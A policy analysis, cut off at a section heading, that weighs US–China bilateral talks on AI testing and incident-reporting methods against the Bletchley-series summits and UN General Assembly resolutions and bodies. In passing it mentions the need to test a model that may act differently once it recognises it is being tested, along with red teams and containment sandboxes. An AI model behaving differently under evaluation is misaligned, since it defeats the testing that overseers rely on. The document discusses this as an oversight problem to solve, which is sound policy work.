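# Separate bilateral talks on AI governance methods, or existing international declarations: which should governments use?

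## The choice and the arguments on each side

In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States expected to exchange best practices with China for testing advanced AI models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange would take place through a bilateral dialogue set up by the two governments. Both had already accepted international texts on AI safety, chiefly the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and a UN General Assembly resolution of 2024, so they did not need a new forum to discuss safe AI. Whether they were right to open one depends on what two governments can do alone that they cannot do as well in a larger group.

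### What governments would exchange

AI governance covers the laws, standards and official routines through which states try to steer how people build and use AI. Governance methods are the tools for doing this, and testing is the most familiar. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, compares it with the crash tests that cars go through before they are sold. Testing an AI model is usually called model evaluation. Testers check what the model can do and how it behaves, for instance whether it would help a user make a dangerous pathogen. Singer adds that the comparison is imperfect because a car doesn't change much after it leaves the factory, whereas developers update a model after release and users discover abilities in it that the testers missed.

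Developers register an AI system by filing its details with a regulator, much as motor vehicles are registered so that the authorities know what is on the road and who is responsible for it. Incident reporting is similar to the practice in aviation, where pilots report near misses so that other crews can avoid them. Between states, an incident channel is an agreed line for one government to warn another of a serious AI event. Other governance methods include auditing companies and labelling AI-generated content.

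A best practice is one of these methods, together with the experience of using it, that one government recommends to another. The experience is harder to get, because a foreign official can read a published regulation but can't learn from it which tests raised false alarms or which filings nobody used.

The United States and China each have something to offer in bilateral talks on AI governance methods. Sheehan (2026) notes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that technical research on the safety of frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached, is well established in the United States and newer in China. China has spent four years building the world's most detailed AI regulations, which include mandatory registration and testing of models. Sheehan also expects some future advances in safety testing to come from Chinese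 laboratories.

### Treaties, declarations, resolutions and dialogues

A treaty legally binds the states that consent to it, usually by ratifying it at home. Sheehan thinks the United States and China probably can't reach binding agreements on AI for now, so the practical choice is between weaker instruments.

A non-binding declaration, such as the Bletchley Declaration, sets out political commitments that are not legally enforceable. A government that ignores one may still damage its reputation. A General Assembly resolution is a formal decision of the UN body in which every member state has one vote. Outside the UN's own budget and internal business, it is a recommendation, so its legal force is close to that of a declaration. But it also carries the authority of the whole membership, and the Assembly can use it to start new initiatives. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening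 US-China divide* describes one, the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly established by resolution and which met in Geneva in July 2026.

An intergovernmental dialogue is a series of meetings between officials. They may draft a joint statement, or only exchange views and agree to meet again. Experts who do not speak for their governments hold similar meetings, which diplomats call Track II.

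### Why the United States and China

Any two governments could face this choice, but the United States and China are the main pair because they build the most advanced models and because most of the proposals and evidence concern them. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quotes Bessent as wanting more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". The gap between the two has narrowed, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate cited by the state-run newspaper China Daily in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The top Chinese models trailed their US rivals by about 3 percent on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15 percent earlier in the year.

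Singer points out that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, wherever its developer built it. Weak testing in Shenzhen therefore puts people in San Francisco at risk, and vice versa. Exchange between the United States and China is also a demanding test, because a method that works between rivals would probably work between allies, who already share a good deal with each other. Success between allies would be much weaker evidence that a method works between rivals.

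### Three options

The first option is a standing channel in which two governments discuss AI governance only with each other. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes a modest version. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly and show each other how they assess and reduce a short list of risks. Neither side would have to give anything up in return.

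Under the second option, the two governments would fold the same exchange into declarations and forums that many states already share. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, wrote mainly for a bilateral audience but say that many of their topics would also suit multilateral settings such as the series of AI summits. They name the International Organization for Standardization as one possible venue for technical standards on reliability and adversarial testing.

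The third option combines the two: governments would hold separate talks and then take the results to a shared forum. Singer sees US–China talks as a foundation for a global conversation, since some remedies, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, work only if countries everywhere adopt them. MacCarthy and Schonander imagine the talks growing into a network of specialised regulators from many countries. They point to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024, as a model, and regret that its founders left China out. They would keep any such forum strictly non-regulatory, so it would pass on testing methods and findings but not rules.

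### The case for a separate track

The first argument is confidentiality. An official who tells dozens of delegations that a national test failed also reveals a weakness that others could attack. In a closed meeting, the official can choose how much to reveal and to whom. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, speaking at an event that China Daily covered, called this "selective sharing", in which the two sides would begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and add to it over time. Unofficial talks give some idea of how privacy helps. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes its long-running Track II dialogue with Tsinghua University as a place to explore questions before governments have fully developed their positions.

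Private talks also let each side observe the other. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports the view of Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, that Washington learns by talking where China is heading with AI and what has worked and failed there. In Sheehan's version of the argument, neither side has to believe the other. If a Chinese official claims to take a risk seriously, Americans cannot verify that by listening, but a long technical conversation tends to show whether the official has thought about the problem.

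Bilateral talks can go into more technical detail than declarations. Drafters who need the agreement of many states write in general terms that those states can accept. Two small teams of specialists can discuss how to organise a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave, or how to test a model that may act differently once it recognises the test. Sheehan raised the second problem at the same Brookings event, along with the design of sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain a model while testers work on it.

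Bilateral talks can happen quickly because the two governments need only each other's consent and do not have to wait for the next summit. This speed matters most in an emergency. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who expects named contacts, an agreed classification of incidents and emergency procedures to help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Sun thinks the US and China would not have to trust each other first, but would only have to accept that they share certain vulnerabilities.

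The last argument for bilateral talks is that two governments can trade concessions in a way that a large conference cannot. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, an essay written after the first official talks in May 2024, recommends several narrow bargains instead of a single treaty. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite, wants agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

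Supporters of a separate track disagree sharply over whether to trade chips for safety, with Washington loosening its export controls on advanced chips and Beijing promising more safety work. Sheehan, Singer, and MacCarthy and Schonander all reject such a trade. Sheehan argues that a government that tests its models only as a concession to a rival will test them badly. A person can therefore support using the channel to exchange methods while opposing its use for bargaining.

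### The case against it

One objection to separate bilateral talks is that they would duplicate existing work. Both governments have accepted the international declarations, and summits, a UN dialogue and standards bodies are already at work. Separate talks would draw on the same few experts. They may also allow each government to cite the talks as proof of effort while doing little about the promises it has already made.

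Other states object that decisions made by two countries will shape systems that everyone uses. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how countries of the Global South are pressing for a place in AI governance by building their own regional frameworks. A private channel between the two strongest powers excludes them. Excluding other countries can also make a governance method less effective. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warns that labels and watermarks for AI-generated content would have limited impact if countries adopted them one at a time. But shared forums have problems too. The 2025 study also found that Russia, Iran and a few others reject multilateral collaboration on AI governance, and that many UN members are indifferent to it.

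Bilateral talks also depend on the wider relationship, because they stop when either government walks away. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety after the talks of May 2024. According to the Project Syndicate essay, Chinese leaders treated those talks as being about US–China relations first and AI second, so the state of relations limited what officials could agree. Even an emergency line can fail when relations are at their worst. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

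Finally, separate talks may help a rival. Semafor asked US senators about the plan in May 2026 and found that opinion did not divide neatly by party. The Republican James Lankford backed the talks and the Democrat Andy Kim was open to them, but another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, thought they would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. Events since then have given more reason for that worry. Lim and Kok report that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of malicious distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone else's. China called the accusation groundless.

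Sheehan concedes that knowing how to test for a dangerous ability is sometimes close to knowing how to build it. He would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability, and thinks a technique that made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Singer would decide by subject, and would withhold the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data from a model, as well as specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. According to the Project Syndicate account, many Chinese experts are suspicious too, and regard American talk of AI risk as a way to lock China into second place.

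### Differing values

Value divergence means differences in what two governments want AI rules to protect, such as free expression or political stability. It complicates all three options. According to the Project Syndicate essay, China's internet regulator requires language models' output to conform to "socialist values" and to the Communist Party's positions on sensitive topics. In the United States, recent Supreme Court decisions suggest that the Constitution may protect some algorithms as speech. Chinese and American officials can use the term "safety testing" with quite different failures in mind.

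Sheehan thinks regulatory tools can often be separated from the purpose they were built for. China built its registration system to keep control of online information, and has since used the same tools for labelling AI-generated content and regulating companion chatbots. Sheehan does not want the United States to copy the Chinese approach, much of which conflicts with American views on free speech and state power, but sees useful lessons in some of the tools.

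Governments' differing priorities cause different problems on each route. In an international declaration, drafters can agree on words such as "safe" that each government interprets differently. Officials in bilateral talks have less room for this, because a test procedure has to specify what counts as a failure. They may find that they can share less than they hoped. If they then take their results to a wider forum, they meet governments with other priorities.

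### Five questions for the cases

Governments have tried both routes before, on AI and on older dangers. Five questions make those attempts comparable.

1. Did it add a commitment? The promise has to be one that the governments had not already made, and both have to own it. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, for example, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) records. That is one side's account, and the other side's readout, its own published account of the meeting, is the natural check.
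2. Did it exchange working detail? Test procedures, results and named contacts count; general principles do not. The danger of helping a rival belongs here as well, since an exchange too thin to help a competitor may be too thin to teach anyone anything.
3. Did it survive political change? A new president or a quarrel over trade can end a channel that was working well.
4. Did others take it up? Other states may adopt a method or join an agreement that two governments began, which would go some way to answer the complaint about exclusion.
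5. What did differing values do to it? They may have blocked an exchange, narrowed it or made no difference, and the answer can vary with the subject. A test for whether a model helps to design a pathogen raises few questions about free expression. A rule on what a chatbot may say about politics raises little else.

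## The Bletchley Declaration and the summits that followed

In November 2023 the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park. Sim reported in *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* that it was the first international agreement Washington and Beijing had signed together since a 2018 deal on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. The declaration is the obvious candidate if any existing text could replace separate talks on AI.

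### Shared risks, national methods

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, says much more about risk than about governance methods. It starts with familiar problems such as bias, privacy and deceptive content, then names two main dangers from frontier models: people may deliberately misuse them, or developers may fail to keep the models' behaviour in line with what humans intend. The signatories are especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they accept that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". One reason they give is that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes the danger hard to predict.

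This was a new joint position for the United States and China. An official from either country who wants to discuss loss of control over AI can point out that both governments have already accepted it as a substantial risk.

The Bletchley Declaration says that developers of unusually powerful models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluation, and encourages them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities. The governments will work together to identify risks and build a shared scientific understanding of them. However, they will build "respective" policies to deal with those risks, collaborating "as appropriate" and recognising that "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". These policies include evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and public-sector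 expertise.

Under the declaration, countries share knowledge of risks but choose their own methods. They may also classify risks according to their own circumstances, and they will cooperate on common principles and codes of conduct only "where appropriate". This wording probably made it easier for the United States and China to sign, since China's mandatory registration and America's voluntary testing both fit within it. It also leaves regulators without guidance on whether another country's method is worth copying.

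The discussions at Bletchley covered more than the Declaration did. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), many participants described their domestic frameworks, including China's. This was a form of exchange, but it took place over two days among about 150 people. Only "a number of countries" joined the companies in a plan for governments to test new models before release. Participants also raised more ambitious ideas, such as testing models early in their training or requiring developers to prove that a model is safe before deploying it, but left these for the next two summits, in South Korea and France.

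### Seoul without China

The Seoul summit of May 2024 came much closer to an exchange of methods. Governments issued three texts there, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and an annex on safety science. The annex lists steps they might take together, including sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring safety incidents, and exchanging or jointly creating evaluations.

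The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued their own statement. They planned to work together on testing guidelines and to share best practices and evaluation datasets through their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. In 2026, Bessent described a very similar exchange as a task for US–China talks.

China signed none of the three texts. Its representatives attended the ministerial meetings, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), but did not join the agreement. The leaders' promise in the Seoul Declaration to promote "democratic values" was awkward for Beijing, but it explains only part of China's decision not to sign. The ministers left that phrase out of their statement, which Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed. China was also willing to discuss AI, as its officials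 met American ones in Geneva that same month for their first official talks on the subject.

### Paris without the United States

China and the United States reversed their earlier positions at the Paris summit in February 2025, when China signed the statement and the United States refused. France, which hosted the meeting with India as co-chair, had widened the programme well beyond safety. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, described a guest list from about 90 countries and a programme in which safety was part of a single track. About 60 countries signed the statement, a broad endorsement of open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable AI.

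The Law Gazette noted that Washington declined to give its reasons, but Vice President JD Vance hinted strongly at them in a speech at the summit. Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* that Vance argued excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry and that American AI must stay free of ideological bias. Vance also warned other governments against cheap technology from "authoritarian regimes", which Hallam took as a reference to China. The organisers' draft had already leaked by then. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, called the draft vague and found only the slightest reference to the aims of Bletchley. RUSI also cited a report in The Times that the United States had insisted on a statement that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

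Britain, which had hosted the first AI summit, declined to sign the third summit's main statement for nearly the opposite reason. The government agreed with much of the statement but thought that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Five months later, Twycross (2025), a British minister, gave the same reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords and pointed out that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

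### New Delhi with almost everyone

Both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes the United States, China, Britain, Russia and Iran. News reports give lower figures because governments kept joining after the summit closed. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) puts the total at 88 on 21 February and 91 three days later.

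| Text | Countries that signed | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28, plus the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration and annex, May 2024 | 10, plus the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27, plus the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60, plus the EU and the African Union | No | Yes | No |
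| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90, plus the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The United States still opposed global rules when it endorsed the New Delhi statement. The White House science adviser told the delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Nawar, in *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, considers the endorsement consistent with this opposition. On this reading, Washington refused the Paris statement because it might lead to constraints from above, and accepted the New Delhi one because everything in it was voluntary. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) similarly interprets the endorsement as a sign that the United States may support non-binding cooperation while opposing formal structures.

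Such wide agreement left the declaration with little substance. The endorsers mostly "take note" of voluntary initiatives on skills, energy and access to computing. They do not mention catastrophic harm or use the word "safety". They do, however, recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform meant to gather technical tools, benchmarks and best practices for anyone to use and adapt.

### A place, a timetable and officials

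Officials who want to compare testing methods need somewhere to meet, a schedule, and counterparts whose job is to meet them. The Bletchley Declaration provides almost none of this. Its signatories looked forward to "meeting again in 2024", the only future date in the text, but it creates no secretariat or working group and gives no official the task of sharing anything. Later hosts held further summits at intervals of six to twelve months, but a summit is a poor setting for confidential technical work. France, for example, invited nearly 1,000 people, from heads of government to artists.

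Two governments can endorse the same declaration without the right specialists attending the summit or ever talking to each other. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, a newsletter report on New Delhi, quoted one participant who found Chinese participation "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year, though this is a single person's impression.

The Seoul ministers supplied some of what was missing by giving the task of sharing to their safety institutes, which have permanent staff and have since tested models together. But China is not part of that agreement, so the agreement can't serve as a US–China channel unless its members invite China to join. The US and China have both recognised the Trusted AI Commons, but nobody has to contribute to it, and because it is open to all, it suits published benchmarks better than frank accounts of failed tests.

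The objection that bilateral talks would duplicate existing declarations is therefore right about principles but mostly wrong about working detail. If American and Chinese officials met privately and produced another statement that AI should be safe and under human control, they would only be repeating the Bletchley Declaration. But no summit has arranged for the two countries to compare test procedures and results, which their officials could do in private talks.

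The Bletchley Declaration seems to anticipate this. It calls for an international research network that "encompasses and complements" other collaboration, including bilateral work. Some observers also saw the declaration as an opening for talks between the United States and China. Richard Ghiasy of Leiden University, whom Sim interviewed that week, called cooperation on AI regulation "low-hanging fruit" for the meeting that Presidents Biden and Xi were expected to hold later that month.

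### What the summits do better

The best argument for the summit series is what it has produced. GovAI's *The AI Summit Series* credits the first two meetings with the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI, voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, several national safety institutes and a scientific report on the risks. Two rival governments could not have arranged most of this alone, because it depended on companies and other states.

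The scientific report matters most for the United States and China. At Bletchley the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead a group of academics in writing it, advised by a panel of representatives from participating countries. Every country at the summit, including China, welcomed the plan. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, and the work became known as the International AI Safety Report. It is meant to give governments a common account of what frontier models can do and what dangers follow, so that they can argue about policy without first arguing about the facts. The United States and China are each more likely to trust such an account from independent scientists than from the other's officials.

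Participants in a private Brookings discussion in July 2026 saw views on AI risk converging across international forums. They partly credited this report and a similar one from a UN scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs. This is the impression of one group of specialists, and policymakers in Washington and Beijing may not share the views of those who attend such forums. The British hosts asked for a study of risks and capabilities, so a regulator can learn from the report what to worry about, but not how a colleague abroad runs a testing programme. Both reports found gaps in how risks are measured and reduced before models are released, which is a reason for governments to exchange methods in some forum.

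A shared forum is also harder to end than a bilateral channel. When the United States refused to sign in Paris, the other governments carried on, and the United States was able to return a year later. This advantage is smaller for exchanges between the United States and China, because the forum can't pass anything between them while one is absent, and one or the other was missing from each of the 2024 and 2025 texts.

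### New hosts, new agendas

The main weakness of the summit series is that each host chooses the subject. Britain chose safety, South Korea added innovation and inclusivity, France chose "action", and India chose "impact", by which it largely meant economic development and wider access to AI. In New Delhi, Kratsios approved of this shift but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic, and complained that too many international forums still had an atmosphere of fear.

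The texts suggest that the changes were real. In Seoul, ministers planned to work out when a frontier model's risks become "severe" and to have proposals ready for discussion before Paris. This was one of the few deadlines the summits set, and it concerned a technical question on which governments could usefully compare their work. According to RUSI, the next host's draft contained no firm commitments. Exchanging testing methods depends on the same people returning to the same problems, and a new host with other interests can end the exchange without anyone deciding that it has failed.

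Companies and civil society groups also attend the summits, but they have little influence over them. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds that states keep the decisive say over agendas and negotiations even in forums that look open to everyone.

Reformers want to make the summit series less dependent on its hosts. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) set out a plan shortly before the Paris summit. Thirty researchers wrote it, including Bengio, the Chinese scholars Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, and Singer and Sheehan, who both argue for direct US–China talks. So some of the people who know the field best do not think governments have to choose between the two routes.

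An update by Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), also called *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, found that the summits had grown but were still organised informally, with an improvised secretariat and agendas that depended on the host. The researchers again called for a lasting secretariat and for hosts to coordinate their agendas. They also want two tracks of participation and additional technical meetings, so that large public gatherings do not displace steady work on frontier models.

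These reforms would supply much of what the Bletchley signatories left out. A secretariat could remind governments of promises such as the one on severe risks, and technical meetings would let specialists see the same colleagues more than once a year. If the reforms were adopted and China took part, the case for separate bilateral talks would be considerably weaker and rest mainly on confidentiality and speed.

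Washington may not allow a permanent secretariat. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", and a secretariat is easy to describe in those terms. Voluntary technical meetings stand a better chance, given what the United States was willing to endorse in New Delhi. The "bilateral diplomacy" Kratsios praised in the same speech was with partner countries that might buy American AI, so it was hardly an endorsement of talks with Beijing.

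Switzerland will host the 2027 summit in Geneva, and the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, Swissinfo reported. The Emirates will also co-chair the Geneva meeting, according to Aletihad's *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026), which gives the two hosts a chance to plan a common agenda. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, has said that Geneva will focus on international law and on building commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. This would change the summits' subject again, to one the United States has already rejected.

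## The UN General Assembly resolutions and the bodies they led to

Every UN member state has a seat in the General Assembly, so it is the widest forum in which the United States and China could compare how they govern AI. The Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States in March and one led by China in July. Each government sponsored the other's resolution. The Assembly has since set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue, both of which the United States now opposes. China has also founded its own international AI organisation.

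### A text on safe AI and a text on access

The American text is the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). Most of its governance methods are in the sixth of its thirteen operative paragraphs, the numbered ones in which the Assembly decides or recommends something. There the Assembly encourages states to promote testing and evaluation of AI systems before deployment, ways for users and outsiders to report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents afterwards, and labels or watermarks on AI-generated content where technically feasible. The paragraph also covers risk monitoring, impact assessments and physical security, but it does not mention registration, which Chinese regulators rely on heavily.

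States are to do all this "where appropriate" and while keeping their "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches", much as the Bletchley signatories kept their "respective" policies. Of the two passages on best practice, one encourages everyone who builds or uses AI systems to share more information with each other on mutually agreed terms, and the other urges governments to share best practices on data governance. "Urges" is stronger than "encourages" in UN drafting, so the Assembly's firmest request for governments to learn from each other is about data governance, not model testing.

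China's text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), aims to help poorer countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions they need to use AI and take part in governing it. The Assembly encourages richer countries, and developing countries with the means, to offer policy exchanges, training, joint laboratories and technology transfer. It also encourages them to hold courses and workshops where officials can share experience and best practices. The resolution thus treats best practices as a form of aid from countries with more experience to those with less. Its operative paragraphs contain nothing on testing before release or reporting incidents, although the preamble reaffirms the March resolution.

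| | US-led resolution, 21 March 2024 | China-led resolution, 1 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Manner of adoption | Consensus | Consensus |
| Sponsors | 123, including China | More than 140, including the United States |
| Governance methods | Testing before release, incident reporting, labelling, risk monitoring, impact assessment | Policy exchanges, training, workshops on best practice |
| Main beneficiaries | All states, with special attention to developing countries | Developing countries |
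| Military AI | Left out | Left out |

The sponsor counts come from ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The article also quotes China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, calling the two resolutions complementary and the American one "more general".

The Bletchley Declaration is still the better text to cite on the dangers of advanced AI, because neither of these texts mentions frontier models, catastrophic harm or loss of control. The March resolution mainly covers risks to development and human rights, such as discrimination, false information and a wider gap between rich and poor countries.

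### What each power accepted by sponsoring the other's text

China was not among the 55 states that sponsored the American draft resolution of 11 March, but it joined "at the last minute", according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). The UN General Assembly's official record lists China as an additional sponsor, and the record for the Chinese resolution lists the United States in the same way. Some of their partners sponsored only one of the two resolutions. Russia sponsored the Chinese one and India the American one.

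A government that sponsors a draft resolution endorses it publicly before the Assembly decides. Consensus is a weaker sign of support, because it only means that nobody asked for a vote. Neither sponsorship nor consensus makes a recommendation legally binding. By sponsoring the American text, China accepted that states should encourage testing before release and the reporting of incidents. This required little change from China, since its own regulators already required tests. By sponsoring China's text, the United States accepted that rich countries should give poorer ones more training, finance and technology, but only "on mutually agreed terms", so no American company has to hand anything over. Neither text sets funding amounts or targets for either government. China's text includes one task with a deadline, a report by the UN Secretary-General on the difficulties of developing countries.

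The resolutions did give each government language to use against the other. When the Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution, which called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", Fu said that American measures did not foster one and attacked a proposed US Treasury rule that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The American resolution of March contains almost the same phrase, so Washington had already accepted the principle and evidently did not think it ruled out the investment rule.

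States with different values agreed on the March resolution, even though much of it concerns values. It calls on states to stop using any AI system that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. China sponsored it while requiring Chinese models to follow the Communist Party's positions on sensitive topics. The United States, China and other states did not have to agree on which systems would fail the human rights standard, because the Assembly named none and gave nobody the job of deciding.

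Mishra (2024), in *From Competition to Cooperation*, saw the exchange of support as a sign of cautious openness, but warned that it might be short-term public relations and that the texts could end up in "cold storage". The warning was fair on working detail, because the resolutions name several methods that two governments could compare but contain no arrangement for comparing them.

### Military AI

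Both resolutions and the bodies that followed cover only civilian AI. This is a limitation for most UN members, but a more serious one for the United States and China because it excludes much of what they most need to discuss. A misunderstanding between their armed forces could do more damage than almost any failure of a commercial product.

Civilian and military AI are also hard to separate when the same general-purpose model can serve both. A model that finds flaws in software helps a company repair them and a military hacker exploit them. Civilian officials at the UN could discuss how to test for that ability, but they would have to stop when the conversation reached how their own armed forces use it.

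Governments prefer to discuss military AI in separate forums for security questions, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. Fu told reporters in July 2024 that China was taking part in negotiations in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, and that it broadly supported the idea of a separate resolution on military AI. But China had refused to join an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and Mishra expected military AI to be a "deal breaker" in later negotiations.

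Two governments can include both civilian and military experts in bilateral talks without asking the Assembly to change a mandate, which is a strong reason to hold those talks separately. No resolution would prevent the governments from discussing their weapons, though they may still refuse to.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Both 2024 resolutions anticipated the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that UN members adopted that September. In the compact, members promised to create an international scientific panel on AI and hold a regular dialogue on governing it. Spain and Costa Rica led months of negotiations over the details of both bodies, which the UN General Assembly approved by consensus in August 2025 in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

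The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. The panel writes one report a year summarising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but does not test models itself. The Assembly wants the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel sets out what researchers know and leaves governments to decide what to do.

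The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its written mandate is very close to the exchange that Washington and Beijing want. Participants are to "share best practices and lessons learned", and their topics include safe AI systems and the compatibility of different countries' approaches. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary of the meeting. UN staff support both bodies, although the Assembly gave them no new budget for it.

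Unlike the AI summits, the Dialogue has a timetable and officials whose job is to organise it. But it is a poor place for confidential work, because the Assembly asked for "open, transparent and inclusive" discussions and companies take part in them.

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's central difficulty is that the evidence on AI may become clear too late for governments to act on it. The panel found, according to Brookings' summary, that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. It also reported that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. Its co-chairs,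 Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, refused to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

Forty experts wrote the report in three months, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, a Xinhua account of the Geneva meeting (Wang and Chen, 2026). One of the experts, Song Haitao, head of an AI research institute in Shanghai, presented the findings on management, governance and reliability. Song said countries of the Global South generally lack the capacity to assess AI technology, audit its safety and set standards for it.

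The panel also plans a shorter brief on how well different governance instruments work. This is the closest thing to a comparison of methods that the UN has under way. A regulator could learn from a careful brief which kinds of rule are supported by evidence. The brief could not include what American or Chinese testers know but have not published, because the panel works from existing research.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In the more than 1,500 written submissions its organisers had received, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Most governments therefore want capacity-building from the UN, which is what the Chinese resolution offered. An exchange about red teams and dangerous capabilities would have to compete for time at a two-day annual meeting with the needs of countries that are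 still trying to get access to AI.

The main proposal from Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which the UN would connect existing initiatives without becoming a regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) explains that smaller coalitions could move ahead on shared problems and others could adopt the results. Costa Rica suggested that the first target, for 2027, be common terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and methods for evaluating models in several languages. American and Chinese officials would need much of this for an incident channel between their countries. Chatham House thinks the work will be most useful among other countries, though, because the UN cannot impose anything on the two strongest powers.

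Several experts at the Brookings discussion that followed were optimistic on balance, and some saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance. Others found it abstract. On the evidence so far, the Dialogue has produced a meeting and a plan for more cooperation but no exchange of test procedures or results.

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). These co-chairs have a harder task than the first pair because the Assembly has asked them to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities. A third Dialogue is not guaranteed, since the Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact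 in the session that opens in September 2027.

### Why the United States objects

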